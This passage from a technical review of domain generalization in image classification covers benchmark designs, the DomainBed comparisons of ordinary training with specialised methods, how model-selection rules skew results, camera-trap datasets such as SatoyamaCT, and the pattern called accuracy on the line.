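- Office-Home has 65 kinds of everyday object as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.
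- DomainNet has 345 classes in six styles, including infographics and quick drawings.

The usual procedure is to train on all environments but one, test on the one left out, repeat for each environment, and average the results. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) still describes these four datasets and the TerraIncognita version of the camera-trap data as the mainstream benchmarks.

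VLCS makes a benchmark of the 2011 experiment by Torralba and Efros, and a drop in accuracy on one of its collections could have as many causes as in the original experiment. PACS and Office-Home keep the meaning of the labels more consistent, since a cartoon horse is still a horse, but they change the appearance of the images far more than a new camera would.

*Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Learning by Augmenting Disentangled Representations* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough idea of the size of the gaps. They thinned out the datasets so that a few classes had most of the training examples, then tested on an even mix of classes, once in environments seen in training and once in new ones. The accuracies are for ordinary training.

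| Dataset | Seen environments | New environments | Gap in points | Relative increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 73.3% | 67.6% | 5.7 | 21% |
| PACS | 90.4% | 76.3% | 14.1 | 147% |
| Office-Home | 61.1% | 52.0% | 9.1 | 23% |
| DomainNet | 44.3% | 33.2% | 11.1 | 20% |

Only PACS shows a relative increase in error close to the doubling seen at new camera traps, largely because its error in familiar styles is low. In percentage points, DomainNet's increase is nearly as large. These figures are only a rough guide, because the models tested in familiar and new environments necessarily had different training data, which may account for part of each difference.

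A failure on these datasets is harder to interpret. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned whether a model can learn to recognise cartoons from photographs at all, as *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) notes. People can, but they have usually seen cartoons before. If the training data lack the information a model needs, a low score reflects the task, not the training method. This doubt applies less to camera traps, because a person who knows coyotes from one set of cameras can generally recognise them at another.

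The small number of environments is another limit. PACS has only four held-out tests, so a method that happens to suit sketches can raise the average without being better at unfamiliar styles in general. Good performance on sketches also gives little reason to expect good performance on images with fog, infrared light or leaning fence posts.

### New test sets for an old task

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid creating any shift. Researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same ImageNet test pictures for almost a decade, and might have tuned their models to those pictures. So Recht and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNet-V2, by repeating the original procedure. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from about the same years, paid online workers to check the labels, and kept 10,000.

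Every classifier's accuracy fell, most by 11 to 14 points. The best classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so it made 63% more errors. Inception-v3, the network used in the 2018 camera-trap experiment, fell from 78.0% to 66.1%.

Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts. Write $L_S$ for the error on the old test set, $L_{S'}$ for the error on the new one, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ for the errors that an unlimited supply of pictures from each source would give:

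$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The last bracket is the effect of chance, which is unlikely to exceed about one point with 10,000 pictures. The first is the effect of tuning models to the old test set. The models with the highest original accuracy tended to lose slightly less, and the ranking hardly changed. If tuning were the main cause, newer models should have lost more, because their designers had more time to tune them. That leaves the middle bracket, a real difference between the two sources of pictures, despite the care taken to avoid one.

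The two sets differed mostly in difficulty. Recht and colleagues had matched them on selection frequency, the share of workers who pick a picture as an example of its class. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, accuracies were almost exactly the same as on the original set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching.

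Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so the measured frequencies were partly due to chance. A picture that 60% of people would select could score 80% by luck. Such pictures are common in the raw Flickr results, which contain many mediocre examples, but rarer in ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered out most of the unclear ones. Among pictures with a measured score of 80%, those from Flickr are therefore less clear on average than those from ImageNet.

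Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case in which the true frequencies in ImageNet and in the raw Flickr results follow two beta distributions, $p_1$ and $p_{\text{flickr}}$, with shape parameters $(\alpha + 1, \beta)$ and $(\alpha, \beta)$. With $n$ workers per picture, the matched set has the distribution

$$\frac{n}{n + \alpha + \beta}\, p_1 + \frac{\alpha + \beta}{n + \alpha + \beta}\, p_{\text{flickr}}$$

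With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, 71% of the new set would resemble ImageNet, as intended, and 29% would resemble unfiltered Flickr. More workers would shrink the Flickr share, but no finite number would reduce it to zero.

To check the real data, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture. Recht and colleagues had measured average frequencies of 71% for ImageNet and 73% for its replica, ImageNet-V2. The new measurements were 85.2% and 80.7%, so the replica was harder. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. About two thirds of the drop therefore came from classifiers' sensitivity to less clear pictures, which is different from failing in an unfamiliar environment.

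ObjectNet, a test set from 2019, takes the opposite approach and uses deliberately different pictures. They show household objects in unusual positions, from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds, whereas web photographs tend to show a chair upright and from the front. Koh and colleagues cite it as evidence that changes of rotation and viewpoint lower accuracy. But an upside-down chair may well be harder to recognise even for a model that has seen many of them. The reference problem is therefore at least as serious as for ImageNet-V2, and ObjectNet cannot settle it because it supplies only test pictures.

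### Altered images

A benchmark can avoid differences between photographs by using the same photographs twice. ImageNet-C (2019) adds noise, blur and other kinds of damage to ImageNet test pictures. The original and damaged sets have the same objects, labels and class mix, so any drop in accuracy must come from the damage.

This design has the tightest control of all, but it doesn't fully solve the reference problem. Heavy blur removes information, so even a classifier trained on blurred pictures would lose accuracy. Separating lost information from unfamiliarity requires training a classifier on the same kind of damage and measuring how much of the drop in accuracy it recovers.

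A more practical doubt is whether performance on artificially damaged images predicts performance in real places. Koh and colleagues report mixed evidence from other studies. In one, training with added blur improved results on naturally blurry photographs. In others, some models that withstood damaged images still failed on new image collections. One method that raised robustness on a standard image dataset consistently lowered it on satellite images. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore some evidence that a model can handle blurry photographs, but only weak evidence that it will work at new camera locations, where the species and scenery also change.

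ImageNet-R collects paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch collects drawings of them. People often mention the two sets together with ImageNet-C, which consists of altered photographs. But their pictures have no originals to compare with, so they are more like PACS, except that the models tested on them have usually been trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

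### Planted correlations

In all the designs so far, a drop in accuracy doesn't reveal which feature the model relied on. To find out, researchers can plant a misleading feature themselves, as Arjovsky and colleagues did in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

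Simple arithmetic gives the score for each strategy. A model that relies on shape is right 75% of the time everywhere. A model that relies on colour is right 85% of the time in training, if the two training environments are the same size, and 10% of the time in the test. A test score near 10% therefore shows that the model failed because it relied on colour, whereas no result from a real camera trap could identify the cause of a failure.

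Waterbirds applies the same idea to photographs, with water birds and land birds pasted onto pictures of water or land. In training, 95% of the birds are on the matching background. Lynch and colleagues consider both datasets too easy or too limited, because coloured digits are much simpler than real backgrounds, and Waterbirds has only two classes and no new backgrounds at test time. They also cite work in which balancing the two classes alone removed most of the difficulty.

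The Spawrious benchmark has 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced them from written descriptions, and a second model captioned them so that the researchers could discard pictures without a visible dog. In the simplest version, 97% of the bulldog pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other show a desert, and the same shares of Labrador pictures show dirt. The remaining pictures of both breeds show a beach. In the test set, every bulldog is on dirt and every Labrador is in the desert. The other two breeds swap jungle and snow in the same way.

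A harder version links groups of breeds to groups of backgrounds. Bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches in one training environment and in snow in the other, while Labradors and corgis appear in mountains and deserts. The background therefore narrows the choice to two breeds but doesn't identify which one. In the test set, the two groups of breeds swap backgrounds, so a model that relies on the background to choose the pair will always choose the wrong pair and score zero.

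With ordinary training, a small standard network scored 72.5% on the easiest version of this group design and 47.0% on the hardest. Guessing would score 25% on either. The planted correlation is perfect in both versions, and only the assignment of backgrounds to breeds differs. Lynch and colleagues chose the assignments by how badly ordinary training did on them, without a theory of why some were harder. Because scores differed by about 25 points with equally strong correlations, a single score can't be read as the effect of a spurious correlation of a given strength.

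Labels for generated pictures can also be wrong, because their accuracy depends partly on how well the generator followed its instructions. A caption that mentions a dog does not confirm that the dog is a corgi. The class mix and the environments, however, are exactly as the designers specified.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, offer an account of when a planted feature takes over. Consider a model large enough to memorise individual training examples, and suppose that the shape of an object always indicates the true label. The background agrees with the true label in a share $\gamma$ of the $n$ examples, and a share $\eta$ of the labels are wrong. A model that relies on shape has to memorise the wrongly labelled examples, $\eta n$ in all. A model that relies on the background has to memorise every example whose label disagrees with the background. The difference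 is

$$n\left[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta) + \gamma\eta\right] - \eta n = n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

In a set of 1,000 examples, the background might match the correct label 90% of the time. With perfect labels, a model that uses the background has to memorise 100 examples, and one that uses shape has to memorise none. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the background model has to memorise 300 and the shape model 250, so the advantage of using shape halves. Backgrounds are often simpler to learn than shapes, so training may settle on the background when that advantage is small.

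Planted correlations are therefore most harmful when they are strong and the labels are noisy, and designers control both the strength and the noise. On real benchmark data, methods that resist the effect of label noise showed no clear advantage over ordinary training. Qiao and Low conjecture that failures caused by spurious correlations may be less pronounced in practice than in synthetic tests. The benchmark results are only indirect evidence for this, because a method can fail to help for many reasons. Colored MNIST and Spawrious show what a model does when a misleading feature's correlation with the label reverses, but they don't measure how often such complete reversals happen in the world.

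### The designs compared

| Design | What changes | What stays fixed | What the gap is measured against | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environments: iWildCam, FMoW | Place or period, with everything that comes with it | The task and list of classes | Familiar environments (iWildCam); for FMoW, also a model trained partly on later images | Which change caused the drop, or how common such drops are |
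| Styles and collections: PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet | Visual style, or the habits of the collectors | Class names | Usually other methods on the same held-out environment; sometimes seen environments | Whether success carries over to ordinary changes of place |
| New test sets: ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet | The photographs, in ObjectNet also pose, angle and background | The task; in ImageNet-V2 also the collection procedure | The original test set | Whether the new pictures are unfamiliar or just harder, unless someone measures difficulty separately |
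| Altered images: ImageNet-C | Noise, blur and other damage | Objects, labels and class mix | The same pictures undamaged | How a model copes with new scenery or species |
| Planted correlations: Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, Spawrious | The link between a chosen feature and the label | The task and the types of feature | The known score of a model that ignores the feature, or accuracy on the usual combinations | How often such links arise and reverse outside the laboratory |

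## Do training methods built for unseen environments beat ordinary training?

Each training image in iWildCam or PACS has a tag for the camera or style it came from. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), ignores the tag. Researchers have published dozens of methods that use it, reasoning that patterns that hold across several training environments will probably hold in a new one. On images, these methods have rarely beaten ordinary training when both received the same tuning, and several of the better-supported gains come from techniques that also ignore the tag.

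### Ordinary training and four alternatives

Let $R_e(f)$ be the expected loss of classifier $f$ in environment $e$. Qiao and Low write the goal of domain generalization as a low loss in the worst environment:

$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R_e(f)$$

Nobody can compute this, because $\mathcal{E}$ includes environments that have supplied no data. ERM minimises the total loss over the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ instead:

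$$\min_f \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R_e(f)$$

This form gives every environment equal weight. Simple pooling gives more weight to environments with more pictures.

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) keeps the worst case but takes it over the training environments only:

$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R_e(f)$$

Group DRO keeps a weight $q_e$ for each environment. After each batch of pictures, it multiplies $q_e$ by $\exp(\eta R_e)$, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and takes a training step on $\sum_e q_e R_e$. Suppose three cameras have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and $\eta$ is 0.01. If the losses stayed the same, the hardest camera's weight would grow from a third to a half after 100 steps and to 94% after 500. Group DRO therefore helps with a training camera whose loss stays high when training minimizes the average loss, but a new camera may be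 difficult in a way that none of the training cameras was.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) treats the network as two parts, a featurizer $\phi$ that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a classifier $w$ that turns those numbers into a label. It looks for features whose best classifier is the same in every environment:

$$\min_{\phi, w} \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ \phi) \ \text{for every } e$$

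In Colored MNIST, the best classifier based on colour would be 80% confident in one training environment and 90% confident in the other, so no single colour classifier is best in both. Shape is equally reliable in both, so a single shape classifier can be best in both, as the condition requires. Because the exact condition is hard to enforce, the practical version replaces it with a penalty, $\lambda \sum_e \|\nabla_w R_e(w \cdot \phi)\|^2$ at $w = 1$, which is zero when no small change to $w$ would lower the loss in any environment.

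CORAL, short for correlation alignment, asks for features with the same statistics everywhere. If $\mu_e$ is the mean of the features in environment $e$ and $C_e$ is their covariance matrix, it minimises

$$\sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \phi) + \lambda \sum_{e < e'} \left( \|\mu_e - \mu_{e'}\|^2 + \|C_e - C_{e'}\|_F^2 \right)$$

The last term adds up the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices.

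Domain-adversarial training (DANN), which Beery and colleagues adapted in 2018 without success, sets the featurizer against a second network $d$ that guesses the environment:

$$\min_{\phi, w} \max_{d} \ \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \phi) - \lambda \sum_{e} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_e}\left[\ell(d(\phi(x)), e)\right]$$

When the mix of species differs between cameras, CORAL and DANN both push the network to discard some of the information that identifies the animal. In the earlier example of two cameras with opposite nine-to-one mixes of rabbits and coyotes, a perfect feature, equal to 1 for rabbits and 0 for coyotes, averages 0.9 at one camera and 0.1 at the other. CORAL penalises that difference, and DANN penalises the feature because its second network can use it to identify the camera correctly 90% of the time. A variant called C-DANN avoids this problem by comparing features only between pictures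 of the same class.

### A contest with equal tuning

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a shared set of datasets and code, to compare such methods under equal conditions. The DomainBed figures below come from the first version of their paper (July 2020). Later tables differ slightly. For example, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives 85.5% for ordinary training on PACS, while the 2020 version gives 85.7%.

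The 2020 version compares ERM with eight other methods on seven datasets: VLCS, PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet, Colored MNIST, rotated digits, and TerraIncognita (camera-trap pictures). For each method and each held-out environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate and $\lambda$. They repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, so their error bars include variation from tuning. They trained 45,900 networks in all.

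ERM averaged 67.0% across the seven datasets, and the best alternative, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. IRM averaged 66.0% and Group DRO 65.5%, mostly because they did badly on DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% and Group DRO 33.7%, compared with 41.2% for ERM.

ERM also beat the best results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in earlier papers, for instance by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS and by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home. They suspect that ERM did better because they used a larger network, trained it on varied copies of the pictures (cropped, flipped or recoloured) and tuned it carefully. The results suggest that the earlier methods' reported advantages came from comparisons with a weak baseline, though some of those methods might have gained as much from the same changes.

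### Choosing the final model

Twenty combinations of settings produce twenty models, and somebody has to pick one. DomainBed has three rules for this:

- Training-environment validation: hold back a fifth of the pictures from each training environment, and pick the model that is most accurate on them.
- Leave-one-environment-out: train with each combination several times, leaving out a different training environment each time. Pick the settings that do best on the environments left out, and retrain on all of them.
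- Test-environment validation, or "oracle" selection: pick the model that is most accurate on held-back pictures from the test environment.

Oracle selection violates the assumption of domain generalization that no data from the new environment are available. To use it, a biologist would have to label pictures from every new camera, which is the work the classifier was supposed to save. The biologist could then simply train the classifier on those pictures.

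When a model is chosen for its accuracy at one location, testing it on different pictures from that location still overstates how well it will do elsewhere. If 20 models are equally good on average across all locations, but each model's accuracy varies between locations with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the 20 at a given location would typically score about 5.6 points above average there and have no advantage anywhere else.

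On TerraIncognita, the accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) rose from 47.2% to 52.7% when its settings were chosen using data from the test location (oracle selection) instead of the training locations. When all nine methods were tuned using data from the training locations, the best and worst were only 3.2 points apart. A paper that tuned its new method on the test location but its baseline on the training locations could therefore report a gain larger than any difference between these nine methods.

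The rule for choosing the final model can also change how well a method appears to work. When the test environment in Colored MNIST reverses the link between colour and label, ERM scored 10.0% and IRM 10.1% under training-environment validation. With oracle selection, which uses data from the test environment, they scored 30.0% and 65.2%. Some of the IRM models had evidently learned to rely on shape, as IRM intends, but colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training environments, so validation there rejected those models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without its own rule for choosing the final model is incomplete.

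*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures how much test information leaks into model selection. It compares the test accuracy of models chosen using test data (oracle selection) with that of models chosen using familiar data. The difference was smaller with more test environments, because a model is less likely to do well in several at once by chance.

Even when every team selects models honestly, information about the test environments slowly leaks into the design of new methods. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that researchers look at the same test environments repeatedly, so over the years they learn which ideas suit them. New methods still use DomainBed's datasets and rules, as *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) does. Researchers have therefore had scores on the four TerraIncognita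 locations since 2020, although the locations are new to each model.

### Four camera locations

TerraIncognita has 24,788 pictures in 10 classes from four of the Caltech camera locations, L100, L38, L43 and L46. Developers train on three locations and test on the fourth. The table gives percent accuracy under training-environment validation, with standard errors for the averages, and also lists the oracle averages. It adds Mixup and MMD because they had the highest averages. Mixup trains on blends of pictures from different environments, and MMD matches features as CORAL does but with a different measure of distance.

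| Method | L100 | L38 | L43 | L46 | Average | Average, oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 37.6 | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 52.7 ± 0.2 |
| Group DRO | 47.2 | 40.1 | 57.6 | 43.0 | 47.0 ± 0.3 | 53.1 ± 0.5 |
| IRM | 52.2 | 43.4 | 57.7 | 38.1 | 47.9 ± 0.7 | 50.9 ± 0.4 |
| CORAL | 48.6 | 42.2 | 55.9 | 38.7 | 46.4 ± 0.8 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |
| DANN | 49.0 | 46.3 | 57.6 | 40.6 | 48.4 ± 0.5 | 51.6 ± 0.6 |
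| Mixup | 60.6 | 41.1 | 58.5 | 35.2 | 48.9 ± 0.8 | 52.9 ± 0.3 |
| MMD | 52.2 | 47.0 | 57.8 | 40.3 | 49.3 ± 1.4 | 52.7 ± 0.2 |

MMD leads ERM by 2.1 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points. Mixup leads by 1.7 points and DANN by 1.2, and each lead is about 1.9 times its standard error. With only three repetitions and eight methods compared with ERM, leads of this size could easily be due to chance. None of the three methods keeps a clear lead under oracle selection.

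The error bars also omit the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of locations. ERM's accuracy ranges from 37.6% at L46 to 57.9% at L43. Relative to ERM, Mixup gained 9.8 points at L100 and lost 2.4 at L46, while Group DRO lost 3.6 at L100 and gained 5.4 at L46. The methods might well have ranked differently on four other cameras.

TerraIncognita weakens the class-mix condition, one of the four that made the 2018 test clean. Each of its tests uses a single location, where the mix of animals can be very different from the mix in the training locations. DomainBed's tables also give no score for familiar locations, so readers can use them to rank methods but not to measure the generalization gap.

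Three training locations may be too few for a method to learn which features stay the same across locations. But on iWildCam, which has more training cameras, Group DRO still had a lower macro-F1 than ordinary training.

### Weight averaging and pretrained models

After 2020, researchers reported larger gains from two ideas that DomainBed had not tested. One is to average the weights of a network, its internal numbers, over the course of training. *SelfReg* (2021) gives the formula for the basic version. Starting at step $m$, the developer saves the weights $\omega$ every $c$ steps and averages the $k+1$ copies:

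$$\omega_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{k+1} \sum_{i=0}^{k} \omega_{m+ic}$$

*SWAD* (2021) averages weights more densely and attributes the benefit to flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Suppose the loss rises as $a\delta^2$ at a small distance $\delta$ from its minimum, and a new environment shifts that minimum by $\delta$. The trained model's loss is then $a\delta^2$ above the new minimum, so making $a$ four times as large makes this increase four times as large. Averaging tends to find flatter regions, where $a$ is smaller.

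The other idea is to stay close to the pretrained model. Networks usually arrive with weights $\theta_0$ from earlier training on a large collection, and fine-tuning on a few environments may erase features that would have been useful elsewhere. The simplest remedy adds a penalty for moving away:

$$\min_\theta \sum_e R_e(f_\theta) + \lambda \|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

A method called MIRO applies the same idea to the network's features, and CLIPood applies it to the outputs.

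Neither the averaging formula nor the penalty compares environments, so any gains from them are stronger evidence for improving ordinary training than for using environment tags. *ERM++* (2023) went further and added weight averaging and a more careful fine-tuning schedule to the baseline itself. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), this improved baseline beat earlier versions of ERM and all the recent specialised methods in its comparison on DomainBed.

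The gains on camera traps remain small. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists ERM at 47.2% on TerraIncognita, the same as in 2020. SAGM, which seeks flat minima, scores 48.8%, and LFME, which trains a separate expert for each environment and has one model learn from all of them, scores 49.5%. The uncertainties are 0.8 to 1.0 points, and LFME scores 3.0 points below ERM on DomainNet. The paper also lists DANN at 38.1% and IRM at 38.7% on TerraIncognita, almost 10 points below their DomainBed scores with the same type of network. Implementation and tuning can evidently affect a score far more than the choice of method.

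Switching the network can also raise or lower scores substantially. In that table, replacing the standard ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, a newer design, raised the score of ordinary training by 5.7 points on DomainNet and lowered it by 5.2 on TerraIncognita.

The highest recent scores come from methods that start from CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. Cheng and colleagues, for example, adjust only CLIP's input prompts and report better results than earlier methods on five datasets, including TerraIncognita. But CLIP's original training may account for most of the performance of these methods.

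In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested this objection. CLIP turns images and phrases into lists of numbers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely each test image matched the phrase "a photo of a" followed by its correct label. This alignment score strongly predicted whether the fine-tuned model classified the image correctly. Accuracy was near zero for the lowest scores and near perfect for the highest. Whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking image was a much weaker predictor.

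They then split the DomainBed test images into those the pretrained model already aligned well with their labels and those it did not. On the well-aligned images, recent methods sometimes beat a model trained on the test environment itself. Every method did poorly on the poorly aligned images, and CLIPood did slightly worse there than an older combination of MIRO and weight averaging. Some images with very low alignment scores may be unclear or wrongly labelled, and no method could be expected to get those right. Even so, if newer methods were better at learning from the training environments, they should have outperformed older ones on the poorly aligned images, and they did not.

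### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The work so far mostly concerns older networks, but newer comparisons on images have not overturned the result. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) tested a new method in 384 planned training runs. The method scored below ERM on all four datasets, by 0.8 points on VLCS and by 3.0 on TerraIncognita. The paper does not claim to have established a difference, because its main test treats each dataset as one observation. There are 16 possible combinations of gains and losses across four datasets, and two of those are unanimous, so even a unanimous result has a p-value of 2/16, or 0.125. With four datasets, this test therefore cannot establish that any method is better or worse than ERM, regardless of the number of training runs.

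*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average improvements of 2.1 to 4.2 points on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home with a new causal method when the pretrained network is frozen and only a small part on top of it is trained. When the whole network was fine-tuned, as in most of DomainBed, the method scored 95.0% and ordinary training (ERM) scored 95.1%. That comparison covered only photographs from PACS, which resemble the pretraining data and leave little room for improvement, so it is weak evidence about harder cases.

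In the largest recent re-evaluation, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare ordinary training (ERM) with eight specialised methods on data that combine several sources, such as video and sound. They call the gains over ERM marginal, which understates their results. In diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, ERM scored 69.9% and a method called MOOSA scored 78.2%, which removes more than a quarter of the errors. When training covered several environments, MOOSA had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons across the study's three tasks, by 1.0 to 8.3 points.

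But MOOSA's advantage may not come from handling environments. According to Dong and colleagues, the method trains the network on extra tasks, such as predicting one kind of signal from another, and balances the signals against each other. Other methods were less consistent. MBCD came first on kitchen videos with sound but last on motor faults, below ERM. A model trained on the test conditions scored 99.9% on motor faults, so even MOOSA lost about 22 points by training on other conditions.

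*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* gives a reason why environment tags might help in some fields but not others. When the relation between input and label changes between environments, a model given information about the environment can provably beat one trained on the pooled data. For example, if two survey teams record jackrabbits under different names, a pooled model has to be wrong for one team, but a model given each team's conventions can be right for both. Camera-trap labels mean the same thing at every location, so identifying the camera helps less.

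### SatoyamaCT: one difficult region in Japan

*SATOYAMACT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026), a new camera-trap benchmark, tests several of these remedies together. It contains 12,642 cropped animal pictures from three regions of Japan where farmland and forest mix, and about 76% were taken at night in infrared. The main tests cover five species, including sika deer and wild boar, and hold out one region at a time. The table gives accuracy for four set-ups. BioCLIP is pretrained on pictures of living things, DINOv2 on images without labels, and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet.

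| Network | Mie | Shizuoka | Wakayama | Wakayama's gap to the mean of the others, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP, frozen | 83.9% | 81.6% | 59.3% | 23.5 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 97.5% | 95.5% | 80.3% | 16.2 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 88.4% | 95.7% | 72.5% | 19.6 |
| BioCLIP, fine-tuned | 86.1% | 93.4% | 62.8% | 27.0 |

Each score comes from a region left out of training, so the gap of 16 to 27 points is between new regions, whereas the 2018 gap was between familiar regions and new ones.

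The specialised methods did not remove the gap between Wakayama and the other regions. Inoshita and colleagues trained a classifier on frozen BioCLIP features with each method and scored it by macro-F1. In Wakayama, ordinary training (ERM) scored 37.1, CORAL 34.0, DANN 35.9 and Group DRO 37.5. Group DRO narrowed the gap from 14.3 to 8.5 points, but almost entirely by lowering the score in Mie from 53.6 to 43.0. It raised the score in Wakayama by only 0.4 points. When they fine-tuned the whole ViT-B/16 network, accuracy in Wakayama was 72.4% with ERM, 71.0% with Group DRO and 72.8% with SWAD.

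Region is partly confounded with camera mode, because the Mie cameras took photographs and the others took video. Inoshita and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only the two video regions. Accuracy on frozen BioCLIP features was 53.1% in Wakayama and 83.6% in Shizuoka, so camera mode cannot fully explain the gap between regions. The data also do not meet the condition of a similar class mix, because raccoon dogs dominate in Mie, deer and boar in Wakayama, and deer and macaques in Shizuoka.

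In another test, Inoshita and colleagues held out one camera placement at a time within Wakayama. The fine-tuned ViT-B/16 scored between 78.4% and 97.5% on the seven placements, compared with 72.5% when it had no training pictures from the region. A network trained on pictures from nearby cameras can therefore recognise Wakayama's animals, which suggests that the gap comes at least partly from training elsewhere, although the researchers call it inherent in the data. Frozen BioCLIP features showed no clear benefit from local pictures, scoring between 47.2% and 76.0% with them and 59.3% without. Local pictures therefore seem to help mainly when training can adapt the features.

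Where no local labels exist, the classifier can leave pictures it is uncertain about to an expert. With frozen BioCLIP features, accuracy in Wakayama rose from 0.593 to 0.815 when the classifier labelled only the 50% of pictures on which it was most confident. If experts labelled the other half by hand without error, overall accuracy would be about 91%. When the classifier left out only the 10% on which it was least confident, accuracy on the rest was 0.629.

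Abstaining when confidence is low cannot catch confident mistakes. In Wakayama, the classifier labelled several hares, boars and raccoon dogs "sika deer" with a confidence of 0.97 to 0.99. A standard correction that rescales confidence to match accuracy increased the average mismatch between the two from 0.088 to 0.147 in Wakayama, but reduced it in Mie and Shizuoka. A confidence threshold that works in one region may therefore let through many more errors in another.

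## Does accuracy in familiar environments predict accuracy in new ones?

If special training methods rarely help, a developer might pick the model that is most accurate in familiar environments and expect it to be the most accurate in new ones. This approach works on many image benchmarks, although nearly every model is less accurate in new environments. Researchers disagree about whether it works because shortcuts do little harm in practice or because the benchmarks fail to expose the harm.

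### One point for each model

To compare many models at once, researchers plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. A model on the diagonal is equally accurate in both kinds of environment, and a model below it is less accurate in the new one. In the pattern called accuracy on the line, the points lie close to a rising straight line, usually below the diagonal.

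When accuracy in new environments closely follows a line against accuracy in familiar ones, the ranking of models carries over, but the gap between the two accuracies can still be large. On ImageNet-V2, for example, the ranking hardly changed even though accuracy fell sharply.

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so on ordinary axes the line would have to bend near the top. Researchers therefore usually stretch both axes with the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2.

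A model can do better in a new environment just because it is a better model everywhere. To remove that effect, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))$$

Here $\beta$ is the OOD accuracy that a line fitted to ordinary models predicts from the model's ID accuracy. They illustrate why $\beta$ is needed with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% ID and 75% OOD, and model B scores 90% ID and 76% OOD. Suppose the line for ordinary models is $\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD}) = 0.8\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID}) - 0.2$.

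| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| The same on the probit scale | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| Predicted OOD value on the probit scale | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Predicted OOD accuracy | 68.2% | 79.5% |
| Actual OOD accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| Effective robustness, in points | +6.8 | −3.5 |

Model A has higher effective robustness, but a biologist with new cameras should still use model B, which is slightly more accurate on them. Effective robustness is more useful to researchers, because whatever makes A do better on new cameras than its accuracy on familiar ones predicts might also help a more accurate model.

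Effective robustness can also be misleading, since a training method could raise it while lowering the model's accuracy in both environments. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in a model's OOD accuracy when the method is applied.

### How tight the lines are

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 with some method meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data. For the ordinary models, a line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on the new images accounted for nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 ($r^2 = 1.00$) and 95% of it on ObjectNet, a set of images of household objects in odd positions. On two sets of video frames, it accounted for 95% and 83%.

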